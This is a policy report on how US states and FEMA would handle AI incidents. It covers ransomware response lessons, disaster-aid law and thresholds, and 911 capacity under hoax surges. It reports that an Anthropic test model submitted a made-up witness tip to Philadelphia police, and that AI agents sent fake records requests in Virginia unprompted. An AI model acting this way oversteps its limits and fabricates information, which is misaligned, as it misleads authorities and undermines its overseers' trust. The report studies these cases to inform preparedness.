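| Reported cost | $1.7 million | About $250,000 for the state's response | $2.5 million for the immediate response | $1.3 million, paid by insurance |
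| Ransom paid | No | No | No | No |

The figures for cost and recovery are not directly comparable. Texas measured recovery only until each local government could open for business, though some still had to rebuild their systems. Its $250,000 figure excludes what local governments spent. Hoodline (2026) reports that Saint Paul's $2.5 million excludes longer-term security work. The state later contributed $1.2 million in disaster assistance, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul cyberattack*. A security executive quoted by NDTV doubted that Nevada's total included the economic cost of closing services.

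### What helped the responders

Some of the emergency managers' most useful work in Colorado was logistics and coordination rather than technical work. Blyth's team had been working 18-hour days, living on pizza and sharing one working drinking fountain. The Office of Emergency Management brought in water, made responders badge in and out so it knew how many people to feed, and got tired staff to rest. At the peak, about 130 people were working on containment each day. Michael Willis, the state's emergency management director, checked each group's progress at daily meetings while the technical staff concentrated on the repairs. In *Lessons in Resiliency*, Willis lists forming a unified command sooner among the things he would do differently.

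Texas had agreed on these roles beforehand. A 2017 law required the technology agency to write a statewide response plan, and the agency spent almost two years preparing with the emergency agency, the state police and the military department. In 2019 legislators also added cyber events to the legal definition of a disaster. Colorado had a plan too, but staff had not rehearsed it enough, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Planning in place, availability of offline backups, and coordination* (2019). Staff had kept the network diagrams on computers that the ransomware encrypted, so responders had to redraw the diagrams from memory.

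Contracts also saved time. Before the attack, Texas had negotiated prices and response times with a security company, and the company's staff had passed background checks. Local governments could use the contract without paying a retainer. Saint Paul hired a specialist firm the day after it detected the intruders.

Texas towns dealt with the emergency agency's district coordinators, whom they knew from other disasters. The state had more trouble working out whom to call in Washington. Crawford told senators that confusion over CISA's role had caused early miscommunications, and she asked for a single federal contact who could bring in other agencies. A state facing an AI incident today would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse because no federal agency clearly leads.

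These accounts come mostly from the people who ran the responses. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas-Sized Attack Gets Texas-Sized Response* (2020) was an award entry, and it dates the last visit to a victim to August 20, two days later than Crawford did. Texas may also have recovered quickly because most of its victims were small governments with few computers. Saint Paul called the Guard within four days and still took months to recover, so an early call does not guarantee a fast recovery. Even so, Colorado's second attack is good evidence that waiting can be harmful.

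### National Guard cyber units

Most states have a cyber unit in their National Guard, as Blyth noted in TechTarget's *Colorado CISO details SamSam ransomware attack, recovery*. A governor can activate it under state command, usually at state expense. The federal government sometimes pays while the governor stays in command. The President can also call Guard members into federal service, and the governor then loses command of them.

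Guard units are useful mainly as extra skilled workers who can arrive quickly. In Colorado, they wore plain clothes so civilian staff would not think the military was taking over. They gave exhausted staff time to sleep and asked at every meeting whether anyone had found new malware. In Saint Paul, Guard members worked with state agencies to restore dispatch information to the computers in police cars and fire engines.

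Governors still turn to the National Guard after cyber incidents. Nebraska's governor authorised Guard help in October 2026 after an incident disrupted phones in North Platte and Lincoln County, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones* (2026).

In an AI incident, Guard members could disconnect an AI system from a county's network, look for damage and help staff work without it. They would be less able to explain why an advanced model had misbehaved. Many Guard members have civilian technology jobs, so activating them might take staff away from a hospital or utility dealing with the same incident.

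### Attacks with AI agents in 2026

Attackers now use AI agents against state and local governments. CISA said in a late-November advisory that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving tools that use agents to automate parts of a break-in. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that the victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA did not give a total. No state appears to have published an account of such an attack as detailed as those from Colorado or Saint Paul.

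Agents do not necessarily run these attacks alone. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack in which a person did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest. The figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) could include attacks in which AI did much less than break into a network.

Small governments remain vulnerable to cyberattacks of any kind. In August, Suisun City, a Californian community of about 30,000 people, declared an emergency after malware hit its 911 systems, according to TechSpot's *A California city just declared an emergency* (2026). In Minnesota, Winona County suffered attacks in January and April. MPR News' *Gov. Walz authorizes state disaster aid for Winona County cyberattacks* (2026) reported on December 5 that Governor Walz had authorised state aid to help with the costs. The aid came far too late to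 help the county respond to the attacks.

When criminals use AI to break into government computers, the lessons from ransomware attacks apply almost unchanged. Responders still have to isolate the network, remove the intruders and restore the data, though they have less time. The lessons apply less well when the AI system itself is the problem.

### When the problem is a private AI model

Colorado contained its attack by cutting off one department from the rest of the state network. Suppose instead that a fault in a widely used AI model made it corrupt hospital and county records. A state could disconnect its own agencies from the model, but hospitals and companies might keep using it. The *State of Hawaiʻi Cyber Disruption Response Plan* (Hawaiʻi State Office of Homeland Security, 2022) specifies that it does not direct the emergency operations of private companies or local governments.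 A state with a similar plan would have to persuade them to act or find separate legal authority to compel them.

The Texas attack is the closest of the four to this situation, because many local governments depended on one supplier. But responders in Texas could go to each town and clean its computers, whereas they would not be able to repair an AI model running on its developer's servers.

This makes contracts more important. A state that buys an AI service could require the supplier to keep records of what the model did, help the state switch to another system and provide an engineer whom the state's technical staff can call at night. But the contract would not cover the supplier's other customers.

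Backups would help if a model had deleted or altered data, but they might not help if the model itself were faulty, since last month's version could have the same fault. Restoring that version would be similar to Colorado's mistake of restoring its computers without removing the attackers' other tools. Agencies would therefore need a way to work without the model, perhaps for weeks. Continuity plans do not always prepare them for this. A senior executive at Colorado's transport department told Willis that its plan was "better suited for a meteor hit than a cyber attack".

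A private model that runs on its developer's servers would be easier to fix than the Texas towns' computers, because the developer can withdraw or correct it for every customer at once. In Texas, one team travelled for more than ten hours to reach a victim. If people have already downloaded a model's weights, however, the developer cannot withdraw or correct their copies.

Even when a fault is corrected quickly, repairing the damage can take a lot of work. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in 911 centres. It withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. No attacker was involved, and the damage was not confined to one state that all the others could help.

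### When there is less time

Saint Paul had three days between the first warning and the attempt to encrypt its servers. Such gaps may get shorter. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that agencies in the United States, Switzerland, Italy and Germany have described familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. A faulty model could also do damage in thousands of places before anyone recognised a pattern.

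Calling early therefore matters more. Texas took about two and a half hours from the first report to a disaster declaration, which is fast for a government but could still be slow against software. A state should decide beforehand which technical staff may disconnect an AI system without waiting for a governor or a meeting. That will sometimes cause an unnecessary outage. This is acceptable for a permit office but may not be for a hospital or a water plant, so the staff who run those services need to help write the rule.

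Even if an AI agent did its damage in minutes, people would probably spend days or weeks repairing it, so they would still need food, rest and clear priorities.

### When every state needs help

Colorado used the Emergency Management Assistance Compact to bring in people from other states so that its own technicians could rest. Those states could send help because they were not facing the same emergency. The compact lets a state withhold resources that it needs for its own protection. If an AI model failed across the whole country at once, most governors would have good reason to keep their specialists at home.

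The COVID-19 pandemic showed that mutual aid can still work in a national emergency if states need help at different times. In April 2020 Oregon lent New York 140 ventilators because its own outbreak was less severe. An AI incident might also affect some states later or less badly, for example because their agencies used a different model. But states could not count on that, since a few companies supply most of the advanced models.

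Other sources of help could run out in the same way. The President might call Guard cyber units into federal service. Private response firms serve many governments and companies, and they might not keep a contractual promise to help within hours if every customer calls at once. Texas needed its technology agency, military department, university specialists, state police and private contractors to help 23 local governments. A state with several hundred victims could not give each one that much help.

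States could prepare by deciding whom they would help first. Texas ranked its victims by the second day, and a similar ranking for AI incidents might put hospitals, water plants and 911 centres ahead of offices that can use paper for a week. States could also share work that can be done remotely. If technicians in Ohio found a safe way to disconnect a faulty model from a common dispatch system, every other state could use their instructions the same day. One team of state specialists could also deal with the model's developer for all the states, so that the developer's engineers did not have to answer the same questions from each one. The states would first have to agree on who would run the team.

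### Exercises with an AI scenario

In June 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry to talk through a security incident involving an AI system. A second exercise that September, with about 150 participants, simulated an AI incident in financial services. CISA used what it learned to write its January 2025 playbook on sharing information. The exercises focused on how agencies and companies would work together, and showed little about how a county would keep its services running.

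A larger federal exercise in 2024 tested a similar dependence, although its scenario involved cloud computing. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) found that organisations were still discovering points of failure and struggling to connect their technical response with the rest of their business. An agency that relied on an outside AI model would probably have the same difficulty.

In October 2026, Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger ordered a statewide plan to prevent and respond to AI-related cyber attacks. She did so after Anthropic's agents submitted fake public records requests to the state's education department without being told to, according to the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026). She also ordered regular briefings with AI companies and a consortium of emergency managers, universities and private companies.

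An exercise would be a good test of that plan. The organisers could tell participants that a model used by hospitals and counties had started altering records, that its developer was not answering the phone and that neighbouring states had refused to send anyone. Payroll, procurement and communications staff should take part along with the technicians. Colorado had held exercises before 2018, but they left out some of the people involved, which Willis lists as one of the state's weaknesses.

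## Would federal disaster aid reach a state hit by an AI incident?

Federal disaster aid would probably reach a state if an AI incident caused a fire, flood or explosion that badly damaged public property. If the incident poisoned people or cut off their power, the state could reasonably hope for a smaller package of emergency aid. If people only lost money, the state might get nothing. The President decides each case, and President Trump has turned down requests far more often than his predecessors, especially those from Democratic-led states.

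### How a governor asks for aid

If an AI agent managing a California reservoir opened the gates and flooded a town, the governor would activate the state's emergency plan, which the Stafford Act requires before a request for major disaster aid. Teams from FEMA, the state and the county would then inspect the damage together, estimate the cost of repairing roads, pumps and schools, and count the homes that people could no longer live in.

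The governor normally has 30 days from the incident to send FEMA a request. The governor must show that the disaster is more than the state and its local governments can handle, and must agree to pay the state's share of the costs. FEMA says it then recommends to the President whether to declare a major disaster. The President can ignore the recommendation. If the request is refused, the governor has 30 days to appeal. A court would be unlikely to overturn a refusal because the Act leaves the decision to the President's judgement.

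If the President approves, FEMA pays at least 75% of the eligible costs of emergency work and of repairing public property. The President can also approve FEMA aid for people whose homes the flood damaged.

The governor could ask for an emergency declaration instead. This is quicker because the state need not wait for a damage assessment, but it mostly pays for immediate work, such as evacuating people and handing out water. FEMA can spend no more than $5 million unless the President decides more is necessary and reports this to Congress.

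### Which AI incidents fit the law?

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act defines a major disaster as either a "natural catastrophe", such as a hurricane or earthquake, or "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". The President must also find that it did enough damage to justify aid. Because the second category applies "regardless of cause", officials responding to an AI incident would not have to prove whether a storm or software had caused a flood. But a water plant adding too much chlorine to a town's supply would not qualify under that wording, because there would be no fire, flood or explosion.

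An emergency is "any occasion or instance" in which the President decides that a state needs federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". Almost any dangerous AI incident could meet this definition. The President could declare an emergency before anyone was hurt, for example while a model was spreading through hospital networks.

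The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, is a good guide to how a President might treat the chlorine case. In January 2016 Governor Rick Snyder asked for a major disaster declaration over lead in the city's drinking water, and estimated the costs at up to $96 million. President Obama refused because the lead had not come from a natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion. He instead declared an emergency, and FEMA helped supply bottled water and filters, with federal aid initially limited to $5 million.

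| AI incident | Major disaster? | Emergency? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model opens a dam's gates and floods a town | Yes, if the damage is severe | Yes | Showing enough damage to public property |
| A model adds too much chlorine to drinking water | Probably not | Yes | Emergency aid would not pay to rebuild the plant |
| Somebody uses a model to make and release a pathogen | Arguable | Yes | Deciding whether an engineered outbreak is a "natural catastrophe" |
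| A faulty model blacks out several states | Probably not, unless it causes fires or explosions | Yes | Businesses bear most of the losses |
| A model corrupts hospital and county records across the country | Probably not | Possibly | There is little physical damage |
| Criminals use AI to empty bank accounts | No | Unlikely | The losses are private and financial |

### When the President can act without a request

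The President cannot declare a major disaster unless a governor or tribal leader asks for it. According to FEMA's *Stafford Act* training page, however, the President can sometimes declare an emergency without a request. Section 501(b) of the Act allows this when the emergency involves a subject for which the federal government has "exclusive or preeminent responsibility". The President must consult the governor if practicable. President Clinton used this power after the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, and President Trump used it for COVID-19 in March 2020.

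An AI-enabled attack by a foreign government would probably qualify for federal disaster aid, and so would a runaway model inside a federal agency's network. A commercial model that failed in a city water plant would be a harder case, because local governments run most water systems and states oversee them.

Section 501(b) could matter most if federal agencies learned of a danger before the states did, perhaps from a classified test. The President could then send help without waiting for 50 governors to ask, though a declaration would not put federal officials in command of state agencies.

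### How much damage is enough?

When FEMA considers a request for help with public property, it divides the estimated cost by the state's population. Since October 1, 2026, it has compared the result with an indicator of $2.01 per person, according to PRIA's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026). The 2020 census counted 39,538,223 people in California, so the state's figure is:

39,538,223 × $2.01 = about $79.5 million

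If the reservoir flood did $60 million of damage to roads, pumps and schools, California would fall short of FEMA's damage threshold. Losing $1 billion worth of private offices and warehouses as well would not change that, because FEMA does not count them toward the threshold.

FEMA also compares each county's damage with an indicator of $5.03 per person. A rural county of 20,000 people would reach that with about $100,000 of damage, which could strengthen a request even if the state's total was low. Other factors include insurance, earlier work to prevent damage and any disasters in the previous 12 months. FEMA assesses damage to homes separately and has no fixed dollar threshold for it.

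The indicator is only a guide. The Stafford Act forbids the government to deny an area aid solely because of a formula based on population or income, so a President can approve a request below the indicator. A President can also refuse one above it. Illinois estimated $27.6 million of damage from storms in August 2026, against an indicator of $24.9 million, but the federal government ruled that aid was "not warranted". Szalinski (2026), in *Documents show state’s disaster request met FEMA’s threshold*, reports that FEMA would not explain why. Only half of the eight counties in the request met their own thresholds, which may have counted against Illinois, but Indiana received aid after the same storms.

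For a very large disaster, FEMA can recommend that the federal government pay up to 90% of the cost instead of 75%. FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets the threshold for this increase at $189 per person, or about $7.5 billion in California. An AI incident would have to damage a great deal of public property to reach that threshold.

### Losses that may not count

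An AI incident could be extremely expensive but produce few costs that FEMA can pay. Thousands of companies might lose billions of dollars in sales if an agent corrupted their records. FEMA's public assistance program pays governments and certain nonprofits, mainly for emergency work and physical repairs. It doesn't replace a company's lost income or a family's stolen savings. A county could probably claim for some of its emergency work, but it is less clear whether FEMA would pay to reconstruct a database if the computers still worked.

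Aid is also less likely when the damage is spread over many states, because FEMA assesses each state separately. The 2020 census counted about 331 million people in the United States. If an incident did $600 million of damage to public property, spread among the states in proportion to their populations, the cost would be $1.81 per person and no state would reach its indicator. If all the damage were in California, the cost would be about $15 per person, more than seven times the indicator.

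FEMA might also ask who was to blame, which it rarely needs to do after a hurricane. Its rules bar payment for damage that a local government caused through its own negligence, so a county that had connected an untested AI agent to its pumps could lose its claim. If the developer was at fault, FEMA would expect the county to try to recover the money from it. The Act also bars FEMA from covering costs that insurance or another source has already paid. A lawsuit against an AI company could take years, and the county would have to pay for repairs in the meantime.

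### What earlier emergencies suggest

COVID-19 is the best evidence that federal aid can reach every state at once. Trump declared a nationwide emergency on March 13, 2020, and within a month he had also approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states, which no President had done before. He approved them even though there were no damaged buildings to inspect and the Stafford Act's list of natural catastrophes does not mention disease. The list only gives examples, and Trump was willing to read it broadly.

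A later President might do the same for a pathogen made with AI, particularly if nobody yet knew where it came from. Corrupted hospital records would be much harder to describe as a natural catastrophe. COVID-19 was also killing thousands of people when the governors made their requests, so few people disputed that their states needed help.

The blackout of August 14, 2003 is a closer comparison for a failure of the power grid. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A software fault had disabled the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room, so its operators did not realise their lines were failing. President George W. Bush declared emergencies for New York, Ohio, New Jersey and Michigan, but no major disasters. Estimates of the economic cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. Federal aid covered only a small part of this, mainly what governments had spent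 on police, generators and other emergency work. New York received its declaration nine days after the blackout began, well after power had been restored.

No President appears to have declared an emergency or major disaster because of a cyberattack. None of the ransomware attacks on Colorado, Texas, Saint Paul and Nevada led to a declaration. After ransomware hit Baltimore in May 2019, the president of the city council asked Maryland's governor to seek one, but none followed. The city expected to spend about $10 million on recovery, more than Maryland's indicator of about $8.7 million, which is based on the $1.50 per person that FEMA (2020) gives for that year. Cost was therefore probably not the main obstacle. The attack had disabled Baltimore's computers but caused no fire, flood or explosion.

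Other federal agencies can sometimes help when FEMA cannot. In February 2024 hackers disabled Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, and hospitals and pharmacies across the country could not get paid. Medicare advanced more than $3 billion to health providers, who had to pay it back out of later claims. Medicare could do this because it already had a way to send them money. If an AI agent destroyed a county's payroll records, there might be no federal agency with a similar way to send the county money.

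### The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund

Congress tried to fill part of this gap in 2021, when it created the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. The secretary of homeland security, not a governor, triggers the fund. To do so, the secretary must consult the national cyber director, find that other resources are unlikely to be enough, and declare a "significant incident." The declaration can come before any harm occurs if an incident seems imminent. CISA can then use the fund to send technical help to governments and companies, or give them grants to replace equipment and software. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it.

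Congress provided only $100 million for the fund, in five yearly instalments of $20 million that ended with fiscal year 2026. Divided equally among the states, that would be $2 million each, less than Saint Paul spent on its immediate response in 2025. The authority to use the fund expires in November 2028. No secretary appears to have declared a significant incident, even for the Change Healthcare attack, so nobody knows how quickly the money would arrive.

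It would also be hard to use the fund for an AI system that simply malfunctioned. The law covers events that endanger information or computer systems "without lawful authority". If criminals used an AI agent to break into a county's network, the break-in would clearly meet that test. But a county that had authorised a model to run its pumps might not be able to show that anybody had acted without authority if the model ran them badly.

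### How Washington is passing costs to the states

While states take on new work with AI, the federal government is asking them to pay for more of their own disasters. In March 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for state and local governments to play a larger part in preparing for emergencies. The order listed cyberattacks, wildfires and hurricanes among the risks they should address.

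The FEMA Review Council, a panel Trump had set up two months earlier, approved its final report on May 7, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the council recommended raising the damage thresholds to account for inflation. FEMA introduced the statewide indicator at $1 per person in 1986 but did not adjust it for inflation until 1999. If it had done so from the start, the indicator would now be roughly $3, and California would need almost $120 million of damage to meet it.

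The council also wanted FEMA to pay states a lump sum up front, rather than reimburse them for each damaged site, using a formula based on the hazard and the number of people affected. This could get money to states sooner. But FEMA can estimate the damage from a hurricane partly because it has seen many hurricanes. It has no such record for AI incidents, so someone would have to estimate the likely cost of a faulty model with little experience to go on.

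At least half of the council's recommendations need action by Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026). The administration could raise the thresholds itself, though FEMA has previously dropped similar plans after heavy criticism. On October 20, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, told state emergency managers that "every state must have the appropriate financial reserves" to begin recovery without waiting for a federal declaration. *Will NYS be paying more for disaster relief?* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hamilton said changes could begin within six months. FEMA had not formally announced any changes when he spoke, according to the Politico report quoted in *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters* (Miller, 2026), and it was still approving aid for storms and floods.

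Aid has already become harder to get. A Politico analysis from March 2026 found that Trump had approved 89% of requests from Republican-led states in his second term and 23% of those from Democratic-led states. Under the previous six administrations, including Trump's first, the rate for both groups was between 70% and 90%, according to Szalinski. *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (Frank, 2026) reports that in July Trump refused aid to New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, although all four met the federal requirements.

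Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under Obama, doubts that politics explains all of this. He told States Newsroom (*FEMA is off the chopping block*, 2026) that many of the refusals involved snow, which the administration does not want to pay for, and that he had not seen it deny aid for a catastrophic disaster. That is somewhat reassuring for a state facing a very serious AI incident, but less so for one facing a moderate incident. California, New York and Illinois, the three states that require AI companies to report incidents, all have Democratic governors.

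FEMA also has fewer people to send. Frank reports that its workforce fell by 22% between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300, and that GAO warned of "critically low staffing levels". The agency had started hiring again by the summer. Payments have been uncertain too. E&E News' *FEMA canceled $11B in disaster payments to states* found that New York and California had been due to receive a third of the canceled money.

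### Grants, courts and Congress

Federal preparedness grants pay many of the planners who would have to learn about AI. Wyoming's emergency agency gets more than 90% of its operating budget from federal funds, and North Carolina's gets 82%, according to ProPublica. FEMA still offered its main grant for state emergency agencies in fiscal year 2026. But the administration's 2027 budget proposed cutting $1.3 billion from state and local preparedness, according to *New FEMA Nominee Will Carry Out Trump’s Agenda of Weakening Disaster Response*, a statement from Climate Power, a group that campaigns against Trump's climate policies.

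States have had some success defending grants in court. In September 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that Homeland Security could not make states help with immigration enforcement in return for emergency funds. That December a judge in Massachusetts ruled that FEMA had unlawfully ended a program that paid for protection against future disasters. But by September 2026, according to States Newsroom, FEMA was telling states that they had to comply with Trump's voting and immigration policies to qualify for homeland security grants, and a group of states and local governments had sued.

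Judges can enforce the rules Congress wrote for a grant, but they have far fewer rules to enforce when a President refuses to declare a disaster. These victories would therefore not help a governor whose request Trump had turned down.

The main bill in Congress, the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act, would make FEMA an independent agency and give states money for repairs sooner. Supporters told a House committee that it would make aid easier to get (Newhouse, 2026, *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers*). The committee approved the bill in September 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by July 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*), and no vote appears to have followed. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

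### Should states pay more?

It is reasonable to ask states to pay for small disasters. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO and FEMA itself have concluded that the damage thresholds are too low. California's annual general fund is more than $200 billion, so a $79.5 million bill should not overwhelm the state. Fugate notes that people in both parties have long discussed moving some of the cost back to the states. A state with its own money can also act sooner. In an AI incident, it could hire specialists on the first day instead of waiting weeks to learn whether FEMA will pay for them.

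The *KeyInsights 2026 Biennial Report* (2026) from NEMA, the association of state emergency managers, counts 38 states that already have their own disaster assistance programs. Of these, 28 help pay for public costs and 15 help individuals.

But these programs may not hold enough money. Tennessee's governor asked for $100 million for a new recovery fund in 2026, and legislators approved $44.2 million. Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined 20 states that receive the most federal disaster money and concluded that their reserves would not last long if most of that money disappeared. Florida had received $14.3 billion from FEMA since 2015. Culvyhouse (2026), in *Trump and Congress want states to take on more responsibility*, argues that West Virginia's legislators have left the state poorly prepared for the change. Lynn Budd, who runs Wyoming's emergency agency and leads the national association,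 agrees that states should build such funds but says it "cannot happen overnight".

The case for federal money is strongest when an incident affects the whole country. Nearly every state has to balance its operating budget, so unlike the federal government, it can't borrow freely to get through a bad year. If an AI failure hit every state in the same week, they would all draw on their reserves at once, possibly while the disruption was also reducing their tax revenue. Hamilton's proposal for "national mutual aid" between states would then be of little use.

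It therefore makes sense for states to pay for an AI incident confined to one city, and for the federal government to pay for much of the response to one that crossed the country. Higher thresholds would sometimes do the opposite. With an indicator of $3 per resident, an evenly spread incident could do almost $1 billion of damage to public property without any state reaching its threshold. Congress could fix this by letting FEMA combine the damage from one incident across states. It could also add serious cyber and AI incidents to the definition of a major disaster, so that a President would not have to interpret "natural catastrophe" broadly to cover them.

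### How a state agency could prepare

A state emergency agency that must take on AI should plan for the possibility of getting no federal money. If its federal grants shrink, it may be tempted to cut its newest work first, which in most agencies would include AI. Cal OES cannot easily cut its AI work because SB 53 requires it to handle incident reports, but an agency in a state without such a law could.

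Legislators could make AI incidents eligible for state disaster money, much as Texas did for cyber events in 2019. Minnesota's aid to Winona County after cyberattacks there shows that a state can pay when FEMA does not. States could also require companies that sell them AI systems to cover the cost of an emergency response if those systems fail, which might be quicker than suing afterwards.

The agency should still give its governor the best chance of getting federal help. It could draft a request for an emergency declaration in advance, since the definition of an emergency fits more kinds of AI incident. During an incident, staff should record overtime, equipment and contractors' work from the first hour, and keep emergency costs separate from ordinary computer upgrades. FEMA will not reimburse costs that a county cannot document, and an AI agent that deletes the county's files might also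 delete its cost records.

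## Can 911 centres cope with a surge of AI-generated hoaxes?

A 911 centre can usually handle a few hoax calls, but a surge could leave people with real emergencies waiting minutes for an answer. In the example below, 70 hoaxes an hour raise the average wait from about 5 seconds to about 5 minutes. Hoaxes do little physical damage, so a state would have a weak case for federal disaster aid. The centre would have to rely on its own staff and any help from neighbouring centres.

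### Why call-takers have to believe the caller

When someone dials 911, the phone network sends the call to one of roughly 6,000 centres, most of which belong to counties or cities. The call-taker first asks where the emergency is, in case the line drops, and then what has happened. The call-taker enters the answers into the dispatch system, so a dispatcher can send police, firefighters or an ambulance while the caller is still talking.

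Call-takers have little to go on besides the caller's account. If a man reports that he has shot his wife and is holding his children hostage, nobody at the centre can check this. Call-takers have to send officers, because a hoax wastes perhaps an hour of the officers' time, while ignoring a real shooting could lead to several deaths. They can also pass on any doubts to the officers, who may then approach more carefully.

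Swatting is making a false report to draw armed police to an address. In a 2017 case that did not involve AI, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead Andrew Finch at his front door in December after a man in Los Angeles reported a killing and hostages there. Finch had no connection with the caller, who received a 20-year prison sentence.

### Hoaxes that used AI

In April 2023 the technology site Motherboard reported that an online account called Torswats was selling swatting calls made with a computer-generated voice. Wired later identified the person behind it as Alan Filion, a Californian teenager. Filion admitted making more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, with targets including schools, places of worship and officials. A federal judge sentenced him to four years in prison in February 2025. It is unclear how many of the calls used a synthetic voice.

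Hoaxers can still do a lot of damage without AI. In late August 2025, false reports of gunmen sent about a dozen American universities into lockdown or drew large police responses, and those calls do not seem to have depended on synthetic voices. AI's main effect may be to increase the number of calls. Filion averaged less than one a day, and someone using software to do the talking could make many more.

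In autumn 2025, teenagers began sending their parents AI-generated pictures of a strange man inside the family home, and some parents called 911. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, warned that officers treat such a call as a real burglary in progress, and in Brown County, Ohio, juveniles faced criminal charges over the prank. These calls are particularly hard for a centre to recognise as hoaxes, and software that detects synthetic voices would not flag them, because the caller is a real, frightened person who believes there is an intruder.

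No public national count appears to separate AI-generated hoaxes from other false calls, so it is hard to tell how fast they are growing.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In the best-documented case of 2026, an Anthropic test model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police with no hoaxer involved. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, it filled in a form on a police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It gave a made-up account of having seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

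Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the company had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, so the model had to judge whether sending a false witness statement to a live site, where detectives might read it, was destructive.

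The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. (ABC News and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) both give this date, but Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) gives October 8.) The police searched their records and found the tip only after Anthropic told them about it.

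The police department called the delay "unacceptable", told Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, and said that technology companies must stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic representatives. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact", and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

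Anthropic's assessment of the impact is fair for this one tip. The police also reasonably said that their safeguards had limited the harm but did not make fabricated evidence in a homicide case less serious. Officials did not explain why the system treated the tip as spam, so it is unclear whether it would catch the next one. Detectives can also take days to check a tip, whereas a 911 call-taker who received an equally plausible false report would have to send somebody within a minute or two.

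### How long would callers wait?

A centre with ten call-takers who spend an average of three minutes on each call can handle 200 calls an hour, or 20 per call-taker. If it normally receives 120 calls an hour, a surge of 70 hoaxes an hour would bring the total to 190, which is still below capacity.

Call centres estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone traffic in the early twentieth century. It uses these quantities:

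- **N** is the number of call-takers, here 10.
- **λ** is the number of calls per hour.
- **T** is the average length of a call, here 3 minutes, or 0.05 hours.
- **A** is the workload, λ × T. It equals the average number of call-takers who are busy at once.
- **P** is the probability that a caller has to wait.
- **W** is the average wait, counting callers who get through immediately as zero.

The calculation has three steps. "N!" means N × (N − 1) × … × 1, and Q is shorthand for a term that appears twice.

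Q = (A^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

P = Q ÷ (1 + A + A²÷2! + … + A^(N−1)÷(N−1)! + Q)

W = P × T ÷ (N − A)

On a normal evening, A is 120 × 0.05 = 6. Q is about 41.7, and the other terms in the second line add up to about 369.6. P is therefore 41.7 ÷ 411.2, which is about 0.101, or 10%. The average wait is 0.101 × 180 seconds ÷ 4, or about 4.6 seconds.

With the hoaxes, A rises to 9.5 and P to 83%. The average wait is 0.826 × 180 seconds ÷ 0.5, or about 297 seconds. The number of calls rises by 58%, but the average wait becomes about 65 times as long because the centre's spare capacity, N − A, falls from 4 call-takers to 0.5. When several people happen to call at once, the centre takes far longer to clear the queue, and more calls arrive in the meantime.

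The National Emergency Number Association, which writes voluntary standards for 911, recommends answering 90% of calls within 15 seconds. The same formula gives the share of calls that would meet this target:

| Situation | Calls an hour | Call-takers | Average wait | Answered within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal evening | 120 | 10 | 4.6 seconds | 93% |
| 70 hoaxes an hour | 190 | 10 | 297 seconds | 21% |
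| Hoaxes, with two extra call-takers | 190 | 12 | 25 seconds | 72% |
| Normal evening, with two posts vacant | 120 | 8 | 32 seconds | 70% |
| Hoaxes, with two posts vacant | 190 | 8 | Keeps growing | Falls towards zero |

The formula assumes that calls arrive at random, that nobody hangs up and that the surge lasts long enough for the queue to settle, which would take many hours at this workload. In a one-hour burst, the average wait would be shorter than 297 seconds. But people who hang up often dial again, and call-takers normally spend more time ringing them back. The hoaxes might also last longer than ordinary calls. If they averaged three and a half minutes, the workload would exceed the centre's capacity and the queue would grow until the hoaxes stopped.

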